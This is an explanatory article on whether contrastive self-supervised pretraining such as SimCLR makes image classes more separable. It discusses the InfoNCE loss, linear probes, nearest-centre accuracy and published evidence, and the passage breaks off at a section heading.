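# Does contrastive pretraining make classes more separable? Measures, theory and evidence from self-supervised learning

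## What contrastive pretraining does and what the question asks

Contrastive pretraining trains a neural network without labels. It makes two altered copies of each input, usually an image, and adjusts the network so that its outputs for the two copies move close together while its outputs for copies of different images move apart. Engineers then reuse the network for other tasks, such as sorting photographs by kind of animal, often with only a few labelled examples. Practitioners often say that this training makes classes "more separable", meaning that the outputs for pictures of cats end up near each other and away from those for dogs. This claim is vague because "separable" has several meanings, some much more demanding than others, and "more" has no stated baseline.

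### One batch, step by step

The best-known method is SimCLR, introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020). Suppose a batch holds four photographs: a tabby cat, a black cat, a dog and a truck. The program randomly alters each photograph twice by cropping and resizing it, perhaps flipping it, distorting its colours and blurring it. This produces eight altered images, called views. One view of the tabby might show its face with a blue tint, and the other might show its flank in grey.

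Each view then passes through the encoder, a large network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. ResNet-50, a standard image network, produces 2,048 of them. A second, much smaller network, the projection head, maps the features to a shorter vector, and the loss is computed only from that vector. After pretraining, engineers discard the head and keep the encoder, because Chen and colleagues found that a linear classifier did more than ten percentage points better on the features than on the head's output. The loss therefore directly shapes the head's output, while most measurements of class separability use the features, so a proof about the head's output need not hold exactly for the features.

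Two views of the same photograph form a positive pair, and two views of different photographs form a negative pair. If one view of the tabby is the reference point, or anchor, its one positive is the other view of the tabby, and its six negatives are the views of the other three photographs. In general, a batch of N photographs gives each anchor 2(N − 1) negatives. Two of the tabby's six negatives also show a cat, but the procedure can't treat them differently from the other four because it assumes that every instance "defines and belongs to its own class" (Falcon and Cho, 2020, *A Framework For Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning And Designing A New Approach*).

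SimCLR draws its negatives from the current batch, so it needs large batches. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced MoCo, the other method that recurs in this literature. MoCo avoids the need for large batches by drawing its negatives from a queue of vectors saved from earlier batches. A second encoder produces these vectors, and its weights are a slow moving average of the first encoder's. At each step, each weight becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the corresponding weight in the first encoder. Because the second encoder changes slowly, vectors from different batches remain comparable. A faster average, which kept 90% of the old value, worked much worse.

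### The InfoNCE loss

Both methods minimise a loss called InfoNCE, which comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. For an anchor vector $z$, its positive $z^+$ and its negatives $z_1^-, \dots, z_M^-$, it is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp\big(s(z,z^+)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(s(z,z^+)/\tau\big)+\sum_{k=1}^{M}\exp\big(s(z,z_k^-)/\tau\big)}$$

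Here $s$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number fixed before training. Smaller values magnify differences in similarity. The exponentials make every score positive, so the fraction can be read as the probability that a classifier picks the true positive from all the candidates. The logarithm turns this probability into a penalty that is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The training loss is the average penalty over all anchors. Some versions leave the positive's term out of the denominator, which affects a few of the proofs but not the basic behaviour.

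In a small example, the anchor is a view of the tabby, with one positive and two negatives, and the temperature is 0.5.

| Candidate | Cosine similarity | exp(similarity / 0.5) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other view of the tabby (positive) | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.534 |
| Black cat (negative) | 0.6 | 3.32 | 0.358 |
| Truck (negative) | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.108 |

The loss is −log 0.534, or about 0.63. The gradient shows how training would lower it. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, showed that the pull on the positive equals the sum of the pushes on the negatives, and that each negative receives a push in proportion to its share. The black cat therefore receives 77% of the push and the truck 23%. If training lowered the black cat's similarity to 0, the same as the truck's, the loss would fall to 0.34. With the original similarities and a temperature of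 0.1, the black cat would receive over 99% of the push.

### Why class separation needs explaining

The formula does not refer to classes. If we swap the two negatives in the table, so that the truck has similarity 0.6 and the black cat 0.0, the loss is still 0.63. Wang and Liu illustrate the same point with four images on a sphere. Swapping two of them, along with their views, leaves the loss unchanged, though only one of the two arrangements puts related images next to each other.

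The loss also works against grouping images by class, since it pushes the black cat away from the tabby, and harder than it pushes the truck away. When a negative comes from the anchor's own class, theorists call it a "class collision", a term used in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2019) and still in *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026). With K equally common classes, this happens in about one of every K random draws. A SimCLR batch of 256 images gives each anchor 510 negatives. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, about 51 of them share the anchor's class. On ImageNet's usual training set, about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the average is about 0.5.

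These collisions reduce classification accuracy. In *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020) trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 once with ordinary random negatives and once using the labels to draw negatives only from other classes. The second version classified images more accurately. They also devised a correction that needs no labels, only an estimate of how common each class is. It raised SimCLR's accuracy on STL-10, another ten-class image dataset, by 4.26 points.

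Raising the temperature spreads the push more evenly over all negatives, which improves the features only up to a point. Wang and Liu pretrained at different temperatures on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and a linear classifier on the features scored 51.8% at a temperature of 0.07, 56.4% at 0.3 and 48.3% at 1.0. A simplified loss that pushes every negative equally hard reached only 39.3%. The features therefore get worse when the loss stops concentrating on an anchor's nearest neighbours, even though those neighbours are the images most likely to share its class. Wang and Liu interpret this as a compromise, because too much local push breaks up groups of related images and too little leaves everything crowded into one region.

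Yet classes do become more separable. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, plot CIFAR-10 features before and after SimCLR training. The features are mixed together before training and form visible groups that match the labels afterward. Such plots reduce many dimensions to two, so they are weak evidence on their own, but the accuracy figures are consistent with them. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, call the result surprising and ask why a loss that ignores labels should produce it. Exchanging a cat for a truck doesn't change the loss, so the preference for one arrangement over the other must come from the alterations that produce the views, the architecture of the encoder, or the images themselves.

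### Other ways to train the same encoder

Contrastive pretraining uses negatives to prevent collapse, a failure in which the network gives the same output for every image. If the loss only pulled positives together, a network could minimize it by collapsing. Several competing methods need no negatives because they prevent collapse in other ways.

VICReg (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) pulls positives together and adds two penalties computed over the batch. One applies when any coordinate of the output varies too little from image to image, which rules out a constant output. The other applies when two coordinates vary together, which stops the network from repeating the same information in every coordinate.

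BYOL trains one network to predict a second network's output for a different view of the same image, while the second network's weights slowly follow the first's. No term in its loss prevents collapse. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020), which introduced BYOL, reports that collapse did not occur in its experiments and offers a hypothesis about why. VICReg and BYOL are both called "non-contrastive".

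*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduces DINO, a close relative of BYOL, and describes it as self-distillation. A student network learns to match the output of a teacher network, whose weights are a moving average of the student's. The output is a probability distribution over categories with no assigned meaning. Two adjustments to the teacher's output prevent collapse. Centring keeps any one category from dominating, and sharpening keeps the distribution from becoming uniform.

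Masked autoencoders (MAE) do not compare views. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hide a random 75% of an image's patches, give the encoder the rest, and train a small second network, the decoder, to fill in the missing pixels. The decoder is discarded after training, much like SimCLR's projection head.

Supervised training with cross-entropy is the usual way to build a classifier from labelled images. The network's last layer holds one vector per class, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The formula is almost the same as InfoNCE, with the vector of the image's own class replacing the positive and the vectors of all the classes in the denominator. In practice the two losses differ greatly, because under cross-entropy two images of cats share a target and no term pushes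 them apart.

### More separable than what?

"More separable" can mean more than in an untrained network, more than after another self-supervised objective (one that also needs no labels), or more than after supervised training. The answer depends on which comparison is meant, even with the same architecture, dataset and measure. For example, a linear probe is a linear classifier trained with labels on fixed features. Using one on ImageNet's thousand classes, Grill and colleagues measured 1.4% accuracy for an untrained ResNet-50. In a table compiled by Bardes and colleagues for the same architecture, SimCLR's features score 69.3%, VICReg's 73.2%, BYOL's 74.3% and those of a supervised network 76.5%. By this measure, SimCLR separates the classes far better than an untrained network does, and somewhat worse than each of the other three.

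The first comparison is also the one in which improvement is easiest to show. Grill and colleagues trained a network to predict the outputs of a fixed, untrained random network, and the probe score still rose from 1.4% to 18.8%. Gaps of a few points between trained networks deserve caution because training recipes vary. For a supervised ResNet-50, Caron and colleagues list 79.3%, while Bardes and colleagues list 76.5%.

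The choice of classes matters as much as the choice of baseline. Van den Oord and colleagues pretrained a network on recorded speech, using a stretch of sound and what followed it as the positive pair, then probed the same features for two kinds of class.

| Linear-probe accuracy (%) | Untrained | Contrastive | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 speech sounds | 27.6 | 64.6 | 74.6 |
| 251 speakers | 1.87 | 97.4 | 98.5 |

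Contrastive training nearly matched supervised training in accuracy at identifying speakers but fell ten points short on speech sounds. When van den Oord and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with one that had a single hidden layer, accuracy on speech sounds rose to 72.5%, so much of the missing information was in the features but a linear classifier could not extract it.

Four measures recur in the evidence, and they differ in how strict they are. Linear-probe accuracy is the least strict, since it is high if any set of flat boundaries separates the classes. Nearest-centre accuracy is the share of inputs whose features lie closer to the average of their own class than to that of any other. Directional CDNV (class-distance normalised variance) is low only if classes are narrow along the line joining their averages, relative to the distance between those averages. Full CDNV includes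 the spread in every direction, and it reaches zero in neural collapse, where each class has shrunk to a single point.

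## Linear separability and what probes show

Two classes are linearly separable if a flat boundary can put every member of one class on one side and every member of the other class on the other side. The boundary is a straight line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in higher dimensions, such as the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50's features. To separate cats from dogs, for example, there must be a weight vector $w$ and a number $b$ such that $w\cdot x+b$ is positive for the features $x$ of every cat image and negative for those of every dog image. With more than two classes, each class has its own $w$ and $b$, and every image's score $w\cdot x+b$ must be highest for its own class.

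### Why fitting the training images proves little

This definition is very easy to satisfy for a small set of images. A straight line can split three points on a sheet of paper into two classes in every possible way, unless the points all lie on one line. With four points, a line sometimes can't separate the classes, such as when each class is a pair of opposite corners of a square.

In 2,048 dimensions, 2,049 is the largest number of points that a linear classifier can separate for every choice of labels. To see that it can separate this many, give each point a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1 and look for a $w$ and $b$ with $w\cdot x_i+b=y_i$ at every point. This gives 2,049 linear equations in 2,049 unknowns, which are the 2,048 weights and $b$. The equations have a solution for any labels if the points are in general position, meaning that no hyperplane passes through more than 2,048 of them.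 A linear classifier could therefore separate 2,049 photographs perfectly even if we had labelled them by tossing a coin.

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens beyond this limit. There are $2^N$ ways to split $N$ points into two classes. If the points are in general position in $d$ dimensions, a hyperplane can produce this many of them:

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

For four points in the plane, the formula gives 14 of the 16 possible splits. In 2,048 dimensions, a hyperplane can produce exactly half of all splits of 4,098 points, and the share falls quickly towards zero as more points are added. So if a hyperplane perfectly separated one class from the rest in CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the features would almost certainly carry information about that class. Perfect separation of only 500 images would be no evidence of this. Even with 50,000, the boundary might rely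 on quirks of those images, so researchers score it on images that were not used to fit it, and some also repeat the measurement with random labels.

### The linear probe

In the standard procedure, researchers freeze the encoder, run labelled images through it, record the features, and train a single linear layer on them with cross-entropy. For a ResNet-50 and ImageNet's thousand classes, this layer has about two million parameters, compared with 24 million in the encoder. Researchers then measure the share of held-out images for which the correct class scores highest. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) uses this procedure to assess "linear separability", so in current papers the phrase can mean a percentage rather than a yes-or-no property.

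A probe's accuracy depends on the encoder, the number of labels and where in the network the features are taken from. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026), probes that used frozen features from the SigLIP encoder, along with the class names as text, scored 76.2% with one labelled image per class, 81.3% with four and 85.0% with sixteen. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compares features from different points within the final layer of one vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Average accuracy over 18 datasets was 66.0% at the layer's usual output and 68.2% at an activation inside it. On a dataset of food photographs, the difference was seven points.

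The choice of settings, such as the probe's learning rate, also affects the reported accuracy. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) describes a careful procedure: train on 80% of the labelled images, choose settings on the other 20%, report accuracy on a separate test set, and average the results of five probes per encoder. For many ImageNet results, however, researchers choose settings on the same validation images they use to report accuracy. This probably inflates scores only slightly, but the leading encoders differ by only tenths of a point.

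### Probing is not fine-tuning

Fine-tuning also starts from a pretrained encoder and adds a classifier, but then trains the whole network on the labels. This changes the features, so the final accuracy no longer measures the features that pretraining produced. Chen and colleagues ran both procedures on a wide ResNet-50 that SimCLR had pretrained on ImageNet, and also trained the same network on each dataset from random weights.

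| Accuracy (%) | Linear probe on SimCLR features | SimCLR encoder, fine-tuned | Trained from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 60.0 | 92.1 | 91.3 |
| Aircraft models | 61.2 | 87.0 | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3 | 98.6 | 96.0 |
| Caltech-101 (everyday objects) | 93.9 | 94.1 | 72.5 |

On car models, fine-tuning raises accuracy 32 points above the probe's, to 92.1%. But a network trained from scratch does almost as well, so the fine-tuned score is very weak evidence of how SimCLR's pretraining had arranged the car classes. On Caltech-101, by contrast, a probe on the frozen features beats training from scratch by more than 20 points. SimCLR's well-known result of 85.8% with 1% of ImageNet's labels also comes from fine-tuning, and it is top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the network's five best guesses.

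The terminology can be confusing. Falcon and Cho have a table headed "class separability" and call the procedure behind it fine-tuning, but they freeze the encoder and train a small network with 1,024 hidden units on top. This nonlinear probe can draw curved boundaries, so the 87.6% they report for their own SimCLR on CIFAR-10 doesn't measure how well a flat boundary would do. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) reports results for four kinds of probe on frozen encoders, and only two of them are linear.

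### A test with 1% of the labels

Benato, Falcão and Telea (2023), in *Linking data separation, visual separation, and classifier performance*, tested linear separability with very few labels. They used microscope images of human intestinal parasites, some mixed with "impurities", harmless particles that look much like the parasites. They trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on 70% of the images, without labels, then fitted a linear support vector machine (SVM) to its 512 features using labels for 1% of the images. A linear SVM finds the boundary with the widest margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training points, while tolerating some errors.

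One per cent came to between 17 and 95 images, depending on the dataset. By the counting argument, a hyperplane in 512 dimensions can split that few points under any labelling, so only accuracy on the held-out 30% is informative. The table lists this accuracy alongside that of always guessing the largest class.

| Held-out accuracy (%) | Always guessing the largest class | SimCLR from random weights | SimCLR from ImageNet weights |
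|---|---|---|---|
| Worm eggs, 8 species | 21 | 81.5 | 90.3 |
| Protozoan cysts, 6 species | 39 | 63.8 | 77.2 |
| Larvae and impurities | 87 | 90.1 | 95.0 |
| Worm eggs and impurities | about 66 | 54.3 | 75.9 |
| Protozoan cysts and impurities | 60 | 56.3 | 67.5 |

Benato and colleagues conclude that the features have "a reasonable linear separation between classes". That seems fair for the eggs without impurities, since 17 labelled images were enough to classify four in five of the rest correctly. With impurities, the features that SimCLR learned from scratch did worse than a constant guess on both eggs and cysts. The results in the last column are better throughout, but those networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet, so contrastive training doesn't account for all of the improvement. The test also has no untrained encoder for comparison, so we can't determine how much separability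 SimCLR added. With three random splits per dataset, some averages are very uncertain (the 54.3% has a standard deviation of nearly 18 points).

A second classifier, which assigns labels by distances between features, usually scored lower than the SVM on the same SimCLR features, so the SVM's linear boundaries could use information that the distances obscured. For eggs without impurities, the distance-based classifier reached 76.0% with the network trained from scratch.

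### Separability layer by layer

Probes can also be applied to a network's intermediate layers. Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, used them to compare SimCLR with supervised training. They trained three ResNet-50s with each method on CIFAR-10 and examined the features after each of the network's 16 blocks. Linear-probe accuracy rose steadily with depth in both kinds of network.

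To find out whether the two methods were building the same features, they needed a way to compare networks whose coordinates don't correspond. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, take the dot product between the features of every pair of images and put the results in a table. Centre the table so that its rows and columns average zero, and call the centred tables of two networks $K'$ and $L'$. CKA is their cosine similarity:

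$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K'_{ij}L'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K'^{2}_{ij}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L'^{2}_{ij}}}$$

A CKA of 1 means that both networks arrange the images identically, apart from rotation and overall scale. One of the tables can also come from the labels. Before centring, it has a 1 wherever two images share a class and a 0 elsewhere. CKA then measures how closely the features match the class structure.

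This similarity to the classes also rose through all the blocks of both networks. The two methods had similar features for most of the depth, even though individual blocks added quite different corrections. The features diverged rapidly in the last group of blocks. The supervised networks' features moved sharply towards the class structure, while SimCLR's moved towards it more slowly and became insensitive to the alterations that produce views, so two differently altered copies of the test set gave more and more similar features. The supervised networks developed little of this insensitivity, even to the milder alterations used in their own training.

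Probe accuracy kept rising in both networks while their features grew apart, so a similar trend in probe scores doesn't imply a similar arrangement of the classes. Grigg and colleagues also conclude that learning to ignore SimCLR's alterations makes classes more linearly separable as a side effect, but that learning the classes does not teach a network to ignore the alterations. They suggest that SimCLR performs well because its intermediate layers contain class information, not because its final features resemble supervised ones. On the theoretical side, Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues prove in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations* when a probe can be perfect on every task whose labels the alterations don't change.

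I put more weight on the rising probe curves than on the explanation for the divergence. The supervised networks trained for 300 epochs and SimCLR for 1,300, with different augmentations, so they differed in more than the loss. The evidence also comes from only one architecture and ten classes of small images.

### Why features before the projection head probe better

The trend reverses in the projection head, the last part of a SimCLR network. Grigg and colleagues found that similarity to the classes fell after the head's first layer. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that probe accuracy was more than ten points lower on the head's output than on the features before it.

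Chen and colleagues explain this by arguing that the loss rewards the head for discarding whatever differs between two views of one photograph. Cropping and colour distortion change an object's apparent size and colour, but colour can help to tell a lemon from a lime. With a head, the encoder can keep such information while the head removes it. To test this, they trained small networks to identify which alteration an image had undergone, using either the encoder's output or the head's.

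| Accuracy (%) | Guessing | Features before the head | Output of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of four rotations | 25 | 67.6 | 25.6 |
| Added noise or not | 50 | 99.5 | 59.6 |
| Edge filter or not | 50 | 96.6 | 56.3 |
| Colour or greyscale | 80 | 99.3 | 97.4 |

After the head, rotation could be predicted no better than chance. The experiment shows that the head removes information about the alterations, but not that the class probe does worse because this information is missing. Chen and colleagues call their explanation a conjecture.

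The head also improves the encoder beneath it. In their experiments, probes on the features scored more than ten points higher after pretraining with a nonlinear head than with no head, and about three points higher than with a linear head. *Towards Good Practices in Self-supervised Representation Learning* (2020) notes that adding such a head often does not help supervised training. This roughly fits the explanation, since a supervised loss does not push the network to discard information that identifies the class. Reading features before the head remains normal practice, as in *LeVLJEPA* (2026) and *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026).

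### The ImageNet record

In 2020, SimCLR scored 69.3% with a standard ResNet-50, compared with 63.8% for the best earlier label-free method using that network in Chen and colleagues' comparison. A version four times as wide reached 76.5%, matching a supervised ResNet-50, but it had 375 million parameters rather than 24 million. Scores have since risen by almost 13 points.

| Encoder | How it learned | ImageNet linear probe (%) |
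|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, wide ResNet-50 (2020) | Contrasting views of images | 76.5 |
| ViTAMINS, Swin-S (2026) | Contrasting views of images | 78.0 |
| DINOv3 (2025) | Self-distillation on images | 88.4 |
| SigLIP 2 (2025) | Contrasting images and captions | 89.1 |
| PEcore (2025) | Contrasting images and captions | 89.3 |
| Xray-Visual (2026) | Masked images, then hashtags, then contrasting images and captions | 89.3 |
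| ViT-22B (2023) | Supervised, on billions of images | 89.5 |

The figures for DINOv3, SigLIP 2, PEcore and ViT-22B come from *DINOv3* (2025), which warns that the supervised result used a slightly different protocol.

The leading encoders of 2025 and 2026 used contrastive training, but they follow CLIP rather than SimCLR. In CLIP, the positive pair is an image and its caption, and the negatives are other images' captions. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) counts SigLIP 2 among these encoders and puts its training at 40 billion image–text samples. A caption often names what is in the picture, so it works as a loose class label, and *DINOv3* lists SigLIP 2 and PEcore as "weakly supervised". These encoders' scores are therefore poor evidence that SimCLR-style training, which contrasts views of single images, separates classes.

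Xray-Visual is an even weaker case. In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained it in three stages and measured a smaller version along the way. The smaller version scored 87.1% after learning to predict hashtags and 87.3% after the contrastive stage. Adding SimCLR's loss as a late refinement raised the score by another 0.2 points. They call their 89.3% a new state of the art, but one of their tables gives PEcore the same score.

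DINOv3, which uses self-distillation without negatives, has the best score in the table among encoders trained with neither text nor labels. *ViTAMINS* (Giakoumoglou, Floros and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent result for contrasting views on ImageNet alone, 78.0%. It adds artificial negatives made by mixing and perturbing the negatives closest to the anchor. The same architecture trained with labels reaches 83.0%. The ten-point gap between ViTAMINS and DINOv3 can't be attributed to the loss, because DINOv3 has 7 billion parameters, compared with 50 million for the ViTAMINS network, and was trained on far more images.

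The ranking of the best encoders is also fragile. On ImageNet's validation images with corrected labels, DINOv3 and PEcore tie at 90.4% and SigLIP 2 scores 90.5%. Among smaller models of similar size, *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) reports 83.6% for DINOv3 and 82.0% for SigLIP 2 on ImageNet. The same two encoders score 82.0% and 62.8% on aircraft models, so encoders can be nearly tied on one set of classes and 19 points apart on another.

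### What a probe cannot show

A class can be perfectly separable without being compact. Suppose features have two coordinates. The first is 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, while the second varies from −100 to 100 within both classes. A probe can score 100% using the first coordinate alone, yet many cats lie far closer to some dog than to most other cats. Dividing the first coordinate by a thousand leaves the classes perfectly separable but shrinks the widest possible margin from 1 to 0.001.

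In general, replacing all features $x$ by $Ax$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix, doesn't change the best achievable linear accuracy, because the weights $(A^{-1})^{\top}w$ give every image the same score that $w$ gave it before. This is true even if $A$ stretches each class into a long streak or nearly closes the gap between classes. Actual probes are somewhat sensitive to scale, because their training favours some weights over others. Protocols such as those in *LeVLJEPA* and *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* deliberately remove some of these differences in scale by first rescaling every coordinate to the same variance.

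This limitation of linear probes appears in real encoders. Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained small vision transformers on ImageNet and scored them with a linear probe and with a vote among each image's ten nearest neighbours, which depends directly on distances. DINO and the contrastive method MoBY, which uses ordinary negatives, both scored 72.3% on the probe, but DINO scored 66.5% on the vote and MoBY 64.3%. Adding the artificial negatives to MoBY's loss raised its probe score by only 0.8 points but its vote score by 6.7. The vote doesn't measure compactness either, since a class that formed several tight groups far apart would still score well.

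## Nearest-centre separability and how it grows during training

The nearest-centre classifier replaces the probe's fitted boundaries with one average per class. For each class $c$, it averages the features of the labelled training images to get a centre $\mu_c$. It then assigns an image with features $x$ to the class with the closest centre:

$$h(x)=\arg\min_c \|x-\mu_c\|$$

The nearest-centre rule is also a linear classifier. The squared distance expands to $\|x\|^2-2\mu_c\cdot x+\|\mu_c\|^2$, and the first term is the same for every class, so the closest centre is the one with the highest score $2\mu_c\cdot x-\|\mu_c\|^2$. This score has the form $w\cdot x+b$, with $w$ and $b$ set by the class averages, while training a linear probe can give them any values. Nearest-centre accuracy therefore cannot exceed the accuracy of the best linear classifier. Theorists use this because any upper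 bound they prove on the nearest-centre error also holds for the best linear classifier. *Data-Efficient Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2023) uses this argument, though it calls the rule a "nearest neighbor" classifier, a name that usually refers to comparing a point with individual training examples.

A two-dimensional example shows how the two measures can disagree. Cats are spread evenly along a horizontal line at height 1, from 0 to 20, and dogs along a parallel line at height 0, from 10 to 30. A horizontal line at height 0.5 separates them perfectly. But the centres are at (10, 1) and (20, 0), and the points equally far from both form an almost vertical line near 15. Cats to the right of this line are closer to the dogs' centre, and dogs to the left are closer to the cats' centre, so the nearest-centre rule gets about a quarter of each class wrong. If we shrink the horizontal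 axis a hundredfold, the rule makes no mistakes, while the best linear classifier is perfect both before and after the change.

If the two lines of animals lay exactly side by side, the rule with exact centres would be perfect, however long they were. With exact centres, it confuses two classes only when an image strays more than halfway towards the other centre, measured along the line that joins them. In practice the centres are estimates, and long classes make the estimates poor. In the earlier example, where cats and dogs differ by 2 in one coordinate and vary from −100 to 100 in the other, an average of ten cats will typically miss the true centre by about 18 in the long direction, far more than the gap of 2. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, prove a limit on the nearest-centre error that separates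 the two effects. One term depends on the spread along the line between centres, and the terms that come from estimating the centres shrink as the number of labelled images grows.

### Images first, classes later

Ben-Shaul, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tracked nearest-centre accuracy during training in *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*. Their main experiments use VICReg, which has no negatives, so it is not contrastive. Their results are therefore evidence about self-supervised training in general, and apply to contrastive training only as far as the two kinds of method behave alike.

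They trained small residual networks on CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs, using SimCLR's alterations to make the views. To measure grouping by image, they treated each of 500 training images as its own class, with 100 altered copies of each in the training set and 20 more in the test set. To measure grouping by class, they used CIFAR-100's 100 labels, but only to compute the centres and score the result, not to train the network.

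Copies of the same image clustered before images of the same class did. Nearest-centre accuracy for individual images rose mostly early in training, then levelled off, ending near 100% on the training copies. Nearest-centre accuracy for classes improved throughout training and reached about 41% on the training images, compared with the 1% expected from guessing.

Ben-Shaul and colleagues also divided nearest-centre accuracy by linear accuracy, both on test images. A ratio of 1 would mean that the class averages alone classify as well as a fitted linear boundary. For individual images, the ratio had reached 0.9 by epoch 100. For classes, it rose more slowly and settled at about 0.75, so if a linear classifier scored 60%, the nearest-centre rule would score 45%. The rise in this ratio is more informative than the rise in either accuracy, because both accuracies would go up if the features carried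 more class information, but the ratio goes up only if the classes also group more neatly around their centres.

The early plateau for images is partly a ceiling effect. Once accuracy is near 100%, views of one image could keep moving closer together for the rest of training without changing the score. The order of events is still fairly well supported, because Ben-Shaul and colleagues report similar results on CIFAR-10, on photographs of 101 kinds of food, and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

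### Random targets as a control

The rise for real classes would mean little if training made any division of the images easier to recover. Labels assigned by coin toss are a poor check on this because they have no connection with the images, so no encoder could predict them for held-out images. Ben-Shaul and colleagues needed labels that depend on the image without being meaningful, so they trained a second network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-100 with the true labels. At various points in its training, they used its predicted class for each image as the target. Before training, the predictions are arbitrary, but the same image always gets the same one. By the end they match the true classes, and the stages in between provide a scale from random to semantic.

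They then fitted linear classifiers to the VICReg features for each set of targets. During training, accuracy rose for the targets close to the true classes and barely changed for the most random ones. Pretraining therefore does not make every grouping easier for a linear classifier to predict. The result does not show that the features favour human categories as such, since many other groupings might have improved as much as the true classes.

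The choice of target network also matters. When a vision transformer produced the targets instead of a ResNet-18, the trend was the same, but the VICReg features predicted the transformer's targets less accurately at every stage except the last, where both networks had learned the true classes. VICReg's encoder was convolutional, like the ResNet-18, so a grouping is evidently easier to recover when it comes from a network with an architecture similar to the encoder's.

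### Broader classes and deeper layers

CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, grouped into twenty superclasses of five. The superclass "fish", for example, contains aquarium fish, flatfish, rays, sharks and trout. Ben-Shaul and colleagues tracked linear accuracy for individual images, classes and superclasses, each relative to its value before training. Accuracy for classes and superclasses increased substantially during training, while accuracy for individual images did not. The features therefore come to reflect both levels of grouping. However, linear accuracy for superclasses can be high even if the five classes of fish form separate groups that do not lie around a common centre.

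Their results by layer also rest mainly on linear classifiers. Accuracy rose during training in every layer of a ten-block network, and deeper layers generally did better. But accuracy on the hundred classes peaked before the last layers, and superclasses gained more than classes from the extra depth. Grigg and colleagues found that probe accuracy in SimCLR rose steadily through all the blocks, but they tested only CIFAR-10's ten broad classes, so the difference could come from the classes as easily as from the method.

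The results for random targets were similar. At the end of training, deeper layers predicted every kind of target better than shallow layers did, and their advantage was largest for the targets closest to the true classes. Network width made a considerable difference in all layers and at all stages of training. The 41% comes from one fairly narrow network, with 250 channels per block, so a different encoder could give a quite different figure.

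### The comparison with a supervised network

The same ten-block architecture, trained with labels, reached a nearest-centre accuracy of 100% on the training images, compared with 41% for VICReg. On test images, however, VICReg was slightly more accurate. Ben-Shaul and colleagues conclude that the two networks group the classes to a similar degree.

That conclusion depends on which supervised network we compare. The one that lost to VICReg was trained on unaltered images, while VICReg saw a fresh pair of altered views at every step. The supervised network scored 100% on training images and much less on test images, so it was overfitting, and altering images is a standard remedy for that. When Ben-Shaul and colleagues gave it altered images too, its training accuracy fell slightly and its test accuracy improved significantly. Since VICReg's lead was slight, the improved network very probably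 overtook it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that self-supervised training separates classes as well as supervised training does. It does give good reason to distrust nearest-centre accuracy on training images, because a supervised network can pull those images to their centres without learning to do the same for new ones.

### Class means move apart

Nearest-centre accuracy can be high because classes shrink or because their centres move apart. To see which happened, Ben-Shaul and colleagues measured the spread within classes, the squared distance between class means, and CDNV, which divides the first by the second. They then divided each quantity's value for the true classes by its value for random targets. The CDNV ratio fell during training, so the true classes became better defined relative to random groups. The ratio for spread stayed roughly constant, so the improvement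 came from the growing distance between means.

The total variance of the features is the same however we group the images, and it is the sum of the variance within groups and the variance between their means. Suppose the total is 100 and the means of random groups account for 5, which leaves 95 within groups. If training raises the share between the true classes' means to 10, the squared distance between those means is twice that between the random groups' means, provided that the groups are equal in number and size. The variance within the true classes is then 90, only about 5% less than 95. We should therefore expect a nearly flat ratio for spread as long as class means account for a small part of the total variance. The nearly flat ratio also shows that these features are far from neural collapse, in which the variance within classes would be close to zero.

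These are ratios, so we cannot tell from them whether the spread within classes grew or shrank in absolute terms. The true classes and the random groups could both have expanded.

### What holds for SimCLR

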